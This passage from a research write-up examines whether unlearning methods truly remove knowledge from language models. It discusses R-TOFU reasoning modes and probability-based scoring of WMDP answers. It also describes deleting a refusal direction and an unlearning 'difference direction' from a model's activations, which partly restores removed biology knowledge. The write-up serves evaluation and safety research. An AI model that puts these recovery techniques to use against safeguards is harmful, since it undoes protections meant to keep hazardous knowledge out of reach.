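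When the models had to forget 1% of the authors, most methods steadily lowered the overlap with the correct answers in the default mode. The overlap fell more slowly in the other two modes and sometimes ended up higher than in the default mode. Direct IDK, which trains a model to write "I don't know" as both its reasoning and its answer, appeared to have removed everything by the fourth pass through the data. Yet the same model scored high when the researchers cut its reasoning short. Its refusal may have depended on the reasoning that the evaluator had replaced.

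These scores also need a baseline. Before any training on R-TOFU, the model's replies already had an overlap of 0.40 with the forget-set answers because the phrasing was similar. Training raised this to 0.74. A bare "I don't know" scores close to zero, so a model that stops refusing and starts guessing could rise to about 0.40 without recalling any facts. Only the part of a score above the baseline suggests residual knowledge, and that baseline should come from testing the untrained model in the same mode.

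When a model is given an ordinary forced question, it can still reason before answering, and that reasoning can lead it to a refusal or a wrong answer. Switching to a mode that skips the reasoning can reveal a fact that the model wouldn't otherwise give.

### Comparing replies with internal probabilities

If unlearned models hid their knowledge by refusing or by breaking the answer format, the probabilities of the permitted letters should reveal more knowledge than the written replies. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested this across three model families and eight unlearning methods, including RMU and GradDiff. One score took the model's next token as its answer only if that token was A, B, C or D. The other took whichever of the four letters had the highest probability, even if another token was more likely.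 The two scores largely agreed, and Jang and colleagues conclude that the models were not suppressing knowledge through formatting or refusals.

Part of that agreement follows from the method. When the next token is a valid letter, it is also the most probable of the four letters, so both scores count the same answer. When the next token isn't a valid letter, Jang and colleagues score the reply as 25%, the chance level. So the scores can differ only if choosing the most probable letter does better or worse than chance on those questions.

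After unlearning with RMU, Zephyr gave a valid letter on only 37% of the biology questions. Its most probable letter was correct 38.9% of the time on those questions and 25.2% of the time on the rest, where guessing would score 25%. With about 800 questions in the second group, the margin of error is around three percentage points, so the invalid replies hid little knowledge that letter scoring could detect. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict the right answer from the model's activations at each layer, found no meaningful information either.

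The comparison can show whether a low score comes from the model failing to follow the format or from the answers themselves. A forced score merges the two groups of questions, so it can't separate these causes on its own. But none of the eight methods was refusal training, so the result provides little evidence about models that have learned to say "I don't know".

A more direct test is to remove the refusal from inside the model. In 2026, a researcher took six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and deleted the refusal direction, described earlier, from each model's activations. This worked cleanly in only one model, a variant of RMU, where it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions did not improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points.

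This is evidence that the variant's low score did not come from refusal, but it doesn't show whether refusals hide knowledge in other models. The researcher measured accuracy by comparing the four permitted answers, which already rules out a refusal, and an instruction to answer with a letter suppresses refusal anyway. Deleting the refusal signal could have raised the score only if that signal was also distorting the choice among the answers. The researcher could not run the test on the refusal-trained model, the most relevant one here, because it no longer refused harmful requests and so there was nothing to delete.

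Deleting a different direction from the same RMU variant raised accuracy from 34.3% to 57.9%, compared with 73.2% for the original model. This direction was the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set text. The weights still held knowledge that the forced answers had not revealed, and refusal had not hidden it.

Even that recovery looks smaller in written answers. The researcher asked the model to explain its choices on a sample of questions where the deletion had changed its answer, and only 47% of the explanations supported the correct option. The figure was only 60% on questions the model had answered correctly all along, so the low score was partly because unlearning had damaged the model's ability to explain anything.
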